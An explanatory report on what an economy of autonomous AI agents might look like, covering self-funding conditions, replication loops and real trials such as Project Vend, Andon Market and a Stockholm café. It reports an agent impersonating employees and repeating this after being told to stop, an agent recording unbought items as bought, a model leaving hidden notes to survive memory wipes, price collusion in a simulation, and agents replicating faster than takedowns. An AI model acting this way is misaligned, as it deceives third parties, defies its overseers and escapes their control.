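# What an economy of autonomous AI agents might look like, and why it is hard to imagine

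## What it means for an AI agent to be economically autonomous

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and services. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can write code, operate a web browser and call other software. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a company that has an agent answer its customers' emails or someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight. In an economy of autonomous AI agents, these systems would do a large share of the buying, selling, hiring and producing, and people would approve few of the individual decisions.

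Economists have started to treat the economic autonomy of AI agents as a subject of its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) begins with an instruction taken from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent that managed this would have found the suppliers, set the prices and paid the bills without help. But it would have used someone else's $100,000, and the $1 million would presumably go to that person. The agent is therefore autonomous in one sense but not in another, and it helps to separate the two before asking what an economy of such agents would be like.

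### Three properties

An agent has operating autonomy if it makes the business decisions (what to sell, at what price, to whom, when to give up) without anyone approving each one. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right. An agent has the capability if it knows enough to decide soundly with little oversight, and it has the right if someone has let it commit resources. Economists call this kind of authority over how an asset is used a decision right, and operating autonomy is a bundle of decision rights. An agent with access to the bank account therefore has operating autonomy while the money lasts, even if it decides badly, but a highly capable agent without access does not.

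An agent is self-funding if its earnings cover all the costs of running it, with no subsidy. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is its costs over the same period: calls to the language model, outside software, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and waste from failed attempts. The inequality has no term for human labour. If an engineer spends her evenings fixing the agent without pay whenever it gets stuck, the inequality can hold even though she is subsidising the agent, so "no subsidy" is the stricter test.

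The third property is self-ownership. An ordinary owner of a business holds the residual claim, which is the right to whatever is left after the business has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes. A lender receives the same interest in good years and bad, whereas the holder of the residual claim gains from every dollar the business saves and loses from every dollar it wastes. The owner also has the final say over what the business does, so she can dismiss the manager, change the product or close the shop. An agent is self-owning only if no person or firm has an enforceable claim on its surplus or the power to decide what the agent does.

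In this report, an economically autonomous agent has operating autonomy and is self-funding, but it doesn't have to own itself. An agent can run its business and pay its own bills while giving all its profit to a person who can stop it at any time. Such an agent is an owned agent. If economically autonomous agents become common, owned agents may well be the most common kind.

### Some hard cases

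The three properties come apart in practice. The table gives a verdict on five cases, some of them arguable.

| Case | Operating autonomy | Self-funding | Self-owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable trading algorithm | Over single trades only | Yes | No |
| A loss-making shop that an AI runs on its owner's money | Yes | No | No |
| An agent whose creator collects its surplus | Yes | Yes | No |
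| An abandoned agent with no customers yet, its creator's access destroyed | Yes, if it picks its own work | No | Yes, in practice |
| A profitable corporation | Yes, though people take the decisions | Yes | No |

Typical trading algorithms have only limited economic autonomy, though they look like the oldest autonomous agents in the economy because nobody approves their individual orders. They decide only when to buy and sell, and at what price, while the firm behind them picks the markets, supplies the capital, sets the limits on risk and keeps the profit. Even so, Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that automated trading worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Earning a profit doesn't make a machine autonomous, since a vending machine can earn more than it costs without deciding anything.

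Developers have let an AI system run a shop, choosing the stock, setting the prices and writing to suppliers, with the owner's cash behind it. While the shop loses money, the agent has only operating autonomy. If the shop earns enough to cover its expenses and the agent's own running costs, the agent becomes economically autonomous, even though the ownership hasn't changed.

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that earns a surplus and makes copies of itself. Each uses a cryptographic wallet, an account that requires no proof of identity and is controlled by whoever holds its secret key. In the first, the copies share one wallet with the developer, who can halt them by withdrawing the money. In the second, they keep private wallets but pay the developer a tax, a fraction of anything above a threshold. In the third, each copy keeps all it earns, and the developer has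 no access to the money or the controls. The agent could do the same work for the same customers under all three, but only the third makes it a candidate for owning itself. They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because developers gain from them. Under the taxed version, a developer who cannot change what the copies do would still have a residual claim on their earnings, which normally comes with control.

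An abandoned agent is harder to classify. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an "Agent A" whose creator gives it $50, tells it to take freelance programming jobs, and walks away. It wins a $40 job, spends $30 on model calls and ends with $60. The essay offers this as a parable and says that agents cannot yet survive this way. The story is still a useful test of the definitions, because whether Agent A owns itself depends on details the story leaves out. If its creator kept a copy of the wallet's key, she can return in a year and take the money, so the agent was hers all along. If she destroyed every copy but the agent's own, nobody can redirect it or collect from it, whatever a court might say about who owns the $60. The company that hosts the agent can still switch it off, as Qu and colleagues stress in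 discussing agents with money but only one server. That power matters a great deal, but it doesn't make the company the agent's owner, just as a landlord who can evict a shopkeeper has no claim on the shop's profits. A self-owning agent may therefore still be possible to shut down. It may also be unable to cover its costs from what it earns, as Agent A was on its first morning, when it had $50 but no work.

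I think the corporation is a misleading model of how a self-owning machine would hold property and sign contracts. People often use it because a corporation is an artificial entity that does both in its own name.

A sound company covers its own costs and operates without shareholders approving each decision. But shareholders have a claim to whatever remains after its other obligations are met, and they elect the board, which can change what the company does. Legal personhood lets an entity hold assets but does not make it its own owner. A charitable foundation comes closer to owning itself, since nobody may take its surplus as profit, but trustees still decide how to spend its money.

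Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for something that partly overlaps with all this. Their agent has operating autonomy, funds itself, and can copy itself across hosts and revise its methods when conditions change. But it still pursues goals that its developer set, and under the tax arrangement it pays its developer.

### Software that trades, 1988 to 2026

The idea of programs with their own accounts is much older than language models. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed what they called agoric systems, after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. Computer networks were becoming too large and varied for an operating system to allocate memory and processor time well by fixed rules, and knowledge of what mattered most was scattered among thousands of programmers. Miller and Drexler suggested letting programs buy these resources instead. Machine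 owners would charge for storage and processing, and each program would pass its costs on to the programs or people it served, perhaps adding a royalty for its author. A program that nobody wanted would be unable to pay its rent and would lose its place in memory. They thought all of this could work without artificial intelligence, including programs that bought new hardware as an investment or hired people to solve problems that needed human insight.

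Miller and Drexler expected software to be divided into centrally directed parts that trade with one another, rather than a system where everything is for sale. They drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. His answer was transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction without negotiating it, and goods move between departments without an invoice. Miller and Drexler argued that the same applies to software, because for a small enough exchange between two programs, even the bookkeeping costs more than the trade is worth. They gave this overhead as one reason why nobody had yet built an agoric system.

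About a decade later, IBM took up the idea. Its Institute for Advanced Commerce started with $10 million and 50 scientists, Tech Monitor reported, and built simulated economies of software agents to see how they would behave. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, predicted that billions of agents would be trading information goods and services within the next decade. The agents would be "miniature automated businesses" that bought inputs such as bandwidth, added something and sold the result, often to other agents. Humans would own the agents and receive their earnings. Kephart (2002), in *Software agents and the route to the information economy*, wrote that humans were about to lose their status as the "sole economic species".

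The IBM simulations also illustrate equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do. Kephart and colleagues set five automated sellers to compete over an identical product that cost nothing to make. Half the buyers compared all five prices, a quarter compared two, and the last quarter looked at only one. When every seller picked whatever price would earn most against its rivals' current prices, the sellers undercut one another until the price fell to about 0.02, on a scale where a monopolist would charge 0.5. It was then more profitable to charge 0.5 and sell only to buyers who never compared prices, so prices jumped and the undercutting began again. No set of fixed prices was stable, but there was an equilibrium in which each seller drew its price at random from a calculated range. In that equilibrium, the sellers all earned about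 a quarter of what they would have earned as a cartel.

The billions of miniature businesses did not appear within the ten years. Automated pricing did spread, and Hadfield and Koh say that algorithms already drive prices on digital platforms. The rest of the forecast probably failed because each agent could do too few kinds of task. A program in 2000 could compare fifty offers for a book, but it could not read an unfamiliar contract or write the software a new customer wanted.

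Blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, gave programs a way to hold money, which they had lacked. They also run smart contracts, programs that move funds when set conditions hold. Miller later worked on smart contracts, and he discussed them alongside the 1988 papers in an interview published by Agoric, the company where he is chief scientist. Some groups used smart contracts to set up decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, in which holders of tokens vote on how to spend a common fund. A DAO may have no manager, but its token holders can redirect it, so it is less autonomous than its name suggests and closer to a corporation than to a self-owning agent.

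Language models then made it possible to control these wallets more flexibly than with a fixed rule. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, had its own social-media account and wallet. Spore.fun went further by requiring agents to earn their own wealth and reproduce or face extinction, according to a paper quoted in the blog post *ode to tunnel vision*. Qu and colleagues are unimpressed by the economics of such projects, most of which depend on a single source of income. Typically they issue meme-coins, tokens whose price depends on little besides online attention, rather than sell a service that customers need.

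More conventional agents arrived at the same time, including two from OpenAI. Operator, released in January 2025, uses a web browser by typing and clicking as a person does, and Codex, released that May, writes software. Hadfield and Koh note that the industry billed 2025 as "the year of agents". By early 2026 people were using OpenClaw, a system for running long-lived agents, to trade and to look for freelance work. Agents had also begun to post to one another on a site named Moltbook, which *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes as a shared scratchpad for an ecology of agents. Clark worries that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will become good enough to support such agents. In that case, the companies that sell access to proprietary models could no longer restrain the agents, and the number of agents would depend on how much computing power is available.

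### What is in dispute

Researchers expect different things from the same technology. Yang and Zhai think that most agents will remain proxies for people, because an agent built for its own survival has little economic use and carries considerable risk. Qu and colleagues regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility, and point out that someone may release one for reasons other than profit, such as experiment, ideology or malice. These views are compatible if such agents are rare, though Qu and colleagues argue that even a few could matter.

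An economy in which agents of any of these kinds did much of the work might have a few firms directing enormous numbers of them, or many small agents trading to support themselves, and the surplus could end up with almost anyone. It is still hard to say what such an economy would look like, though people have been thinking about it since 1988. IBM's researchers had a working model, but their deadline passed. Hadfield and Koh add a difficulty that better models would not remove. They see the outcome as a design choice, so forecasting the agents partly means forecasting rules and institutions that nobody has created yet.

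## When an agent can pay its own way

An agent earns and spends one job at a time, so the condition for funding itself is easiest to see for a single job. On average, the agent comes out ahead if

p × P > compute + tools + failures + capital + human help

Here p is the chance that the customer accepts the work and pays, and P is the price. The first three costs are much the same as those in the inequality from Qu and colleagues, with model calls and rented servers combined as compute. Failures are the extra costs of things going wrong, such as refunds, second attempts and spoiled stock, but not the lost fee, which p already accounts for. Capital is what the money tied up in the business could have earned elsewhere. If $100,000 would have earned 5% in a bank, using it to open a shop costs $5,000 a year. Human help, paid or not, costs what the helper could earn elsewhere in the same time. Capital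 and human help both matter in developers' trials.

### Agent A's accounts

An agent's profit margin can be thin. Agent A, the imaginary freelance programmer that started with $50, spends $30 of each $40 fee on compute and keeps $10. Its creator told it to copy itself once its balance passed $150, and to give the copy $50. If every job succeeds, its balance reaches exactly $150 after ten jobs and $160 after the eleventh, when it can make its first copy. That leaves it with $110, so it needs only five more jobs before it can make another.

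Suppose one job in five fails, and a failed job still costs $30 but earns nothing. Expected revenue per job falls to 0.8 × $40 = $32, and expected profit falls from $10 to $2. At a 75% success rate the agent breaks even on average, and below that it loses money.

Agent A can also run out of cash even though its jobs are profitable on average. It pays for compute before the client pays for the work, so it needs $30 to start a job. If its first job fails, it has $20 left and can't start another. At an 80% success rate, it is more likely to go broke than to make a copy.

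| Chance of success | Expected profit per job | Lowest price that breaks even | Chance of affording a first copy before going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | $30.00 | 100% |
| 90% | $6 | $33.33 | 82% |
| 80% | $2 | $37.50 | 45% |
| 75% | $0 | $40.00 | 24% |
| 70% | −$2 | $42.86 | 10% |

More capital would help a good deal. If it started with $100 instead of $50, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would reach its first copy in about 81% of cases. Human help can quickly wipe out the profit. If an engineer's time is worth $60 an hour, ten minutes of it costs as much as Agent A makes on a successful job.

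### Earning, copying and adapting

Qu and colleagues describe three loops that an agent would have to keep going to survive without a sponsor: earning, replication and adaptation. In their sequence, a sponsor pays for the agent at first, and the agent then learns to fund itself, then to copy itself and finally to revise its own methods.

In the earning loop, the agent sells something online, receives the money in a cryptographic wallet and spends it on model calls and servers, keeping a reserve for weeks when it earns less. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for both model calls and servers. Qu and colleagues list possible sources of income, including freelance projects in animation and architectural design, financial trading, and an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also cite a reported cost of about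 $1 an hour to run the language model MiniMax-M2.5. An agent running all week at that rate would spend $168, so an income of $200 would leave $32 for everything else.

We lack evidence that an agent can keep paying its own way for long. Qu and colleagues interpret existing benchmarks as showing that agents can earn more than their computing costs on a range of tasks. But most benchmarks give an agent one isolated task at a time, while a business also has to find its next customer. Freelance platforms may ban accounts they identify as automated. Strangers can also use prompt injection, planting instructions in a message or web page that lead the agent to send its money away.

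The replication loop starts when the agent has saved enough to rent another server. It sends its code, settings and memory there and starts a second instance, which can earn and copy itself in turn. The group of copies persists if new ones appear faster than companies and authorities can shut them down. Qu and colleagues write this as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown), so if hosting companies remove ten copies a week, the agents must start more than ten. The loop requires a surplus, which few agents have shown they can earn, and hosts that don't ask for proof of identity. Unless the copies run an open-weight model on their own servers, they all buy model calls from outside companies, and one company could cut off many copies at once.

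In the adaptation loop, the agent watches its profits, failures and bans, then proposes a change to its methods and tests it. It puts the change into use and reverses it if results get worse. This is hard to do well in a market, where a good week may be luck. Qu and colleagues warn that a simple version of the loop may chase short-term signals or discard methods that used to work. Agent A could win three jobs in a row after cutting its price and conclude that the lower price was right, even though it would have won them at the old price.

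### The office vending machine

The longest-running public trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts language models in charge of small businesses. Its first partner was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the first phase of Project Vend, the two companies had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office and named the agent Claudius. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions, which told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius had web search and a tool for keeping notes.

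Claudius lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff talked it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, well below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. They gave it customer records, a web browser, links for collecting payment before an order, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. They also added two agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a designer of custom merchandise called Clothius. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

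The chief executive probably contributed little to this. Discounts fell by about 80% under Seymour Cash, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole revenue from a sale. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic gives more credit to a routine procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. This made prices higher and waiting times longer, but also more realistic.

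Of all these businesses, the vending machines have come closest to paying their way, though people still did much of the work. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved each purchase, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface. Staff also stopped Claudius and Seymour Cash from agreeing to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law prohibits, and from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Some tungsten cubes became profitable, helped by a laser machine that Andon Labs bought to engrave them. Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures account for the cost of the machine, the staff time or running Claude.

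The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each, before any costs. At that scale, a few hours of an engineer's time each week could easily cancel the profit.

Claudius's results also depended on its customers. Anthropic's staff eventually grew tired of trying to trick it, which helped its margins. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had not tired of this. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, they manipulated their office machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

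Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more confident about the later machines. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. He has an obvious interest in the claim, and the same article describes a test that went less well. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent named Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused illegal requests and recognized a forged letter as fake, but it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It bought everything the night before, and the supplies barely arrived in time. Petersson said the agent does well with one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

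### The simulated year

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, compares models more cleanly because nobody has to stock a real machine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current version in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees, while suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end with about $63,000. Epoch AI concludes that even the best models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

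In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of $63,000, but the comparison isn't fair, since competition should reduce an agent's earnings. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what a good plan could achieve, not a score that a person got by running the simulation.

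### A shop with a lease

Andon Market is a much harder test than a vending machine because it has rent and staff to pay. Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and selected two employees. Soon after the shop opened in April 2026, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

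The founders were right. The German trade site etailment reported that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the AI alone.

These figures are incomplete. If the shop's revenue went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 from the budget over the five months. Rent cost $37,500 and the AI another $20,000, leaving $2,500 for stock, fittings, the mural and the wages of two full-time employees. No San Francisco shop could cover all that with $2,500, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from elsewhere. If the revenue did not go back in, the shop spent only about $40,000 from the budget, which leaves even more costs unaccounted for. Published accounts do not make clear which costs the $100,000 was meant to cover.

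The shop's own loss is easier to estimate. It spent $57,500 on rent and AI and took in $20,000 in sales, so it was at least $37,500 short before paying for stock or labor. The $40,000 fall in the budget therefore probably understates Andon Market's loss.

Luna calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The shop's takings averaged roughly $130 a day. Even $500 a day is only $15,000 a month. Rent is $7,500 and the AI costs about $4,000, which would leave $3,500 for the stock and two full-time wages, so the estimate makes sense only if someone else pays some of these bills.

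Some of the shortfall comes from poor decisions. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, almost twice the usual $25, and ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Demand was also weak. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers. A human manager might have lost money on the same premises, and Andon Labs has not run a similar shop under a person for comparison. The founders also wanted to discover where an agent fails, rather than find the most profitable business for one.

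People did more for Andon Market than staff the counter. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and formally employed the staff on guaranteed pay. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes most decisions without human input but asks "the Board" when tools break or it is unsure about strategy. Andon Labs also stepped in several times when Luna failed to follow employment law.

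*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the more serious interventions. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna thus had autonomy over stock and prices but much less over employment, and the shop's costs never included the time Andon Labs spent.

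### A café without an identity card

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in May that the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs attributed some of the spending to opening costs. Mona had also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu. One of the company's staff blamed these purchases on past orders dropping out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove.

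Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of Mona's tokens, the units of text by which model companies charge, matched or exceeded the café's revenue. Ten purchases at a generous $10 each would bring in $100 a day, which would have to cover ingredients, premises and baristas, so the café would struggle even if Mona were free. Many of the early visitors had come to talk to Mona through a telephone in the café, and few of them may have had a reason to do so again.

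The baristas made and served all the coffee, but Mona also needed people for their legal identity, which is harder to price than labour. Running a business in Sweden is nearly impossible without BankID, a digital proof of identity that Mona couldn't use. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona chose suppliers that didn't ask for BankID, and signed a three-year electricity contract on that basis without comparing prices. People had to register the business and file its taxes because both required BankID. Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* recounts that after the company told Mona to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

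Qu and colleagues list identity checks among the main obstacles for an agent with no human behind it. In Stockholm, these checks made an agent's purchases more haphazard even though it had a company behind it. Without that backing, an agent would have to pay someone to sign for it, or stay in parts of the economy that don't check identity.

### Cheaper models and the cost of a finished job

It might seem that these businesses only have to wait. The price of a fixed level of AI capability has been falling, and Qu and colleagues expect cheaper operation to bring self-funding agents closer. But an agent gets paid for finished jobs, and the compute cost of a finished job depends on more than the price of a token:

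compute cost per finished job = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

If the price of tokens halves and the agent uses twice as many to plan and check its work, an attempt costs the same as before. The agent may still earn more if it succeeds more often. Suppose Agent A could raise its success rate from 80% to 95% by checking its code more carefully. Its expected revenue would rise from $32 to $38 a job, so it could spend up to $6 more per job on compute without being worse off. An agent that fails often has good reason to spend its savings on reliability, and its compute bill may then hardly fall.

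Petersson told KTVU that Andon Labs would replace Luna's model as new ones came out and try to always use the best available. The best model is seldom the cheapest, so a business that keeps moving to the newest one may benefit little as the price of last year's capability falls, although it should get better decisions for its money.

Luna's $20,000 bill, spread evenly over every hour of five months, comes to about $5.50 an hour, more than five times the reported running cost of MiniMax-M2.5. The comparison is loose, because Luna uses a different company's model and has security cameras, a phone line and two employees to deal with. Still, it suggests that a low advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to what it costs to run a business with an agent.

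Cheaper compute also helps an agent less when compute is a smaller share of its costs. Compute is Agent A's only cost, so if that cost halved and it charged the same price, its profit on a successful job would rise from $10 to $25. Andon Market would have lost money even if Anthropic had charged it nothing, because five months' rent was nearly twice its sales. Falling compute prices should therefore help agents that sell software, text or designs well before they help one that has to rent a shop.

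### When rivals arrive

An agent that meets the condition today may not meet it for long, because its profit gives others a reason to copy it. Suppose that every job succeeds and that anyone can set up an agent with Agent A's costs. If Agent A charges $40 a job, a newcomer can offer $38, win the work and still make $8. Another can offer $35. The bidding stops near $30 because nobody gains by going lower, and the $10 Agent A used to make on each job goes to customers through lower prices.

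A more reliable rival can push the price below what a less reliable agent needs to break even. An agent that spends $30 a job and succeeds 95% of the time breaks even at a price of about $31.60. At that price, an agent that spends the same but succeeds 80% of the time would lose almost $5 a job, even though its costs and success rate are the same as when it made $2.

Falling costs help an agent only temporarily. If the compute for a job drops from $30 to $15, an agent that gets the lower price before its rivals can earn well for a time. Once they all have it, competition pushes the price of the job down towards $15. Human businesses face the same pressure, but a rival café needs premises and staff, whereas a rival software agent may need only a wallet and some code. Qu and colleagues expect cheap copying to push down pay for standardised online tasks, and they warn that opportunities become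 less profitable as platforms and competitors respond. Agent A's own copies would bid for the same jobs it does, which is one of the pressures behind the evolution among copied agents discussed in a later section.

Competition doesn't always go this far. In IBM's simulations, sellers of an identical product kept some of their profit because a quarter of the buyers looked at only one price. A good reputation, a licence or a convenient location can protect a margin for years. Claudius was conveniently located in the building where its customers worked, and Seymour Cash could tell it never to accept a margin below 50%. That rule would be hard to keep with a competing machine across the corridor. Project Vend is therefore better evidence that an agent can run a small protected business than that it could compete successfully in an open market.

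Price agreements might also protect agents' margins, if the agents kept to them. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, the models started to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

An agent in a competitive market could keep operating while earning just enough to cover its costs, as many small businesses do, but its position would be fragile. If it only breaks even on average and its results vary from job to job, a long enough run of failures will eventually empty its account, however much it started with, unless someone puts in more money. A firm that owns thousands of agents can cover one agent's losses with the others' earnings, but Agent A has only its own $50.

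## How AI agents differ from the people and firms that economics describes

A rival can copy an AI agent but not a person. Much of economics depends on people being hard to copy, and on each person having only 24 hours a day, a private memory, and tastes that an employer has to accept. Textbooks rarely list these as assumptions because they have always been true. Some of them don't hold for AI agents, and others hold only in part.

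### Copying a trained worker

An accountant can't copy her training to another person. If demand for accountants jumps, firms bid up their pay, because new ones take years to train. Economists use that delay to explain why shortages of skilled people last and why skilled people earn more. Training also has to recoup its cost within one working life, which limits how much is worth buying.

A firm that has trained an AI accountant can copy its skill by copying the software. Suppose the training costs $1 million and each copy uses $5,000 of compute a year. A single copy costs $1,005,000 in its first year, but with a thousand copies the training comes to $1,000 each and the cost per copy falls to $6,000. At that scale it can make sense to spend far more on training an AI than anyone would spend on training a person. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay published on Dwarkesh Patel's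 website in January 2025, extends the idea to whole teams, so that a small group that once worked well together could be copied to take on a thousand projects at once. The essay gives only 25% confidence that its picture is roughly right.

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich, and nonrival if it doesn't, as with a recipe. A human accountant's skill is in effect rival, because clients can get it only by using up her hours. An AI agent's skill is closer to nonrival because the agent can be copied, but its hours are still rival because every copy needs its own processor time. The essay's claim that another copy of a top engineer "costs pennies" can therefore apply only to making the copy, not to running it. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, costs about $5.50 an hour, so ten thousand copies doing the same job would cost about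 $55,000 an hour, and each would need its own shop.

Because AI agents can be copied, a surge in demand for accounting would raise the price of compute more than the pay of accountants. The premium for rare skill would go to whoever controls the trained model. A human engineer can take what she knows to a competitor, but a model's owner can keep the model from competitors unless someone steals or publishes it.

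### Speed and parallel work

In the textbook theory of labour supply, a person divides a fixed day between paid work and everything else, and an employer must pay enough to make the next hour worth giving up. An agent has no leisure to give up, so it is worth running whenever another hour of its work earns more than the compute costs. Its owner can also run many copies at once.

Running copies of an agent in parallel saves time but not necessarily money. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, 5 of which are spent reading background material. Ten copies could split the other 95 hours, but each would have to do the reading, so each would work for 14.5 hours. The project would finish in less than a sixth of the time but use 45% more compute. Coordinating the copies would take further compute, and some projects can't be split at all.

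An owner can also pay for an AI agent to think more about a single decision. In a hypothetical from the essay on automated firms, Google spends $100 billion a year on compute for an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which could compare a thousand strategies before picking one. A human chief executive has only so many hours in a day, however much the company spends. The thousandth strategy will presumably add less than the tenth, so a firm would still have to decide how much compute to buy, as it does with steel.

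An AI agent's speed doesn't make the world outside the computer any faster. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, could write to fifty suppliers in a minute and still wait a week for its tungsten cubes. Luna's speed doesn't shorten Andon Market's three-year lease.

### Memory that can be shared or erased

When an experienced employee leaves, the firm loses much of what she learned. Economists use this loss to explain why firms pay to keep long-serving staff. AI agents can pass on what they learn more easily. If one copy discovers that a supplier cheats, it can write a note that ten thousand others read before their next order. Hadfield and Koh argue that a firm can duplicate improvements across all its agents, which matters for how large a firm might grow. But stored knowledge is useful only if an agent consults it, and one agent, Luna, lost track of an attendance policy it had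 written.

The ability to erase an agent's memory may be the bigger departure from human economics. Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it she has no need to pay. A human consultant who read the material for her couldn't forget it on demand, but an AI agent could read it, report whether it is worth the price, and then lose all memory of it if the answer is no.

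The seller would need proof of the deletion. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, expecting its developers to wipe its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. They add that an agent might choose not to record something because ignorance would help it in a negotiation.

Forgetting causes trouble for the theory as well. Hadfield and Koh refer to a puzzle about an absent-minded driver, which works like this. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

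4p(1 − p) + p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when he drives on at each exit with probability p = 2/3. But when he reaches an exit, he can reason that under this plan there is a 60% chance it is the first. By one calculation, he should now drive on with a probability of only 1/3. His best plan seems to have changed, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn. Theorists disagree about which calculation is right. An agent that starts each of several identical negotiations with a blank memory is in much the same position as the driver.

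### Preferences that someone can set

Economists mostly take people's tastes as given. They infer those tastes from choices, and judge an outcome partly by whether people get what they want. Employers have to work around their staff's tastes, since most employees would rather do less work for the same pay.

Developers can partly choose an AI agent's preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave an open-weight model preset attitudes to financial risk through fine-tuning, which is further training toward a chosen objective. The model's choices afterwards closely matched the targets. An investor could in principle have an agent trained to be as cautious as she is, whereas it is hard to find a human adviser who matches her so closely.

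The same flexibility can hurt everyone in a negotiation. Suppose two agents are dividing $100 that their owners receive only if the agents agree. If one owner builds an agent that refuses anything below $70, and the other agent will accept any positive amount, the first owner gets at least $70. But the second owner has the same reason to build a stubborn agent, and if both do, the agents can't agree and neither owner gets anything. Human negotiators can reach the same deadlock, but a person with orders to hold out for $70 may give in when the deal is about to collapse. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a game of choosing preferences, and warn that it could become a race to the bottom.

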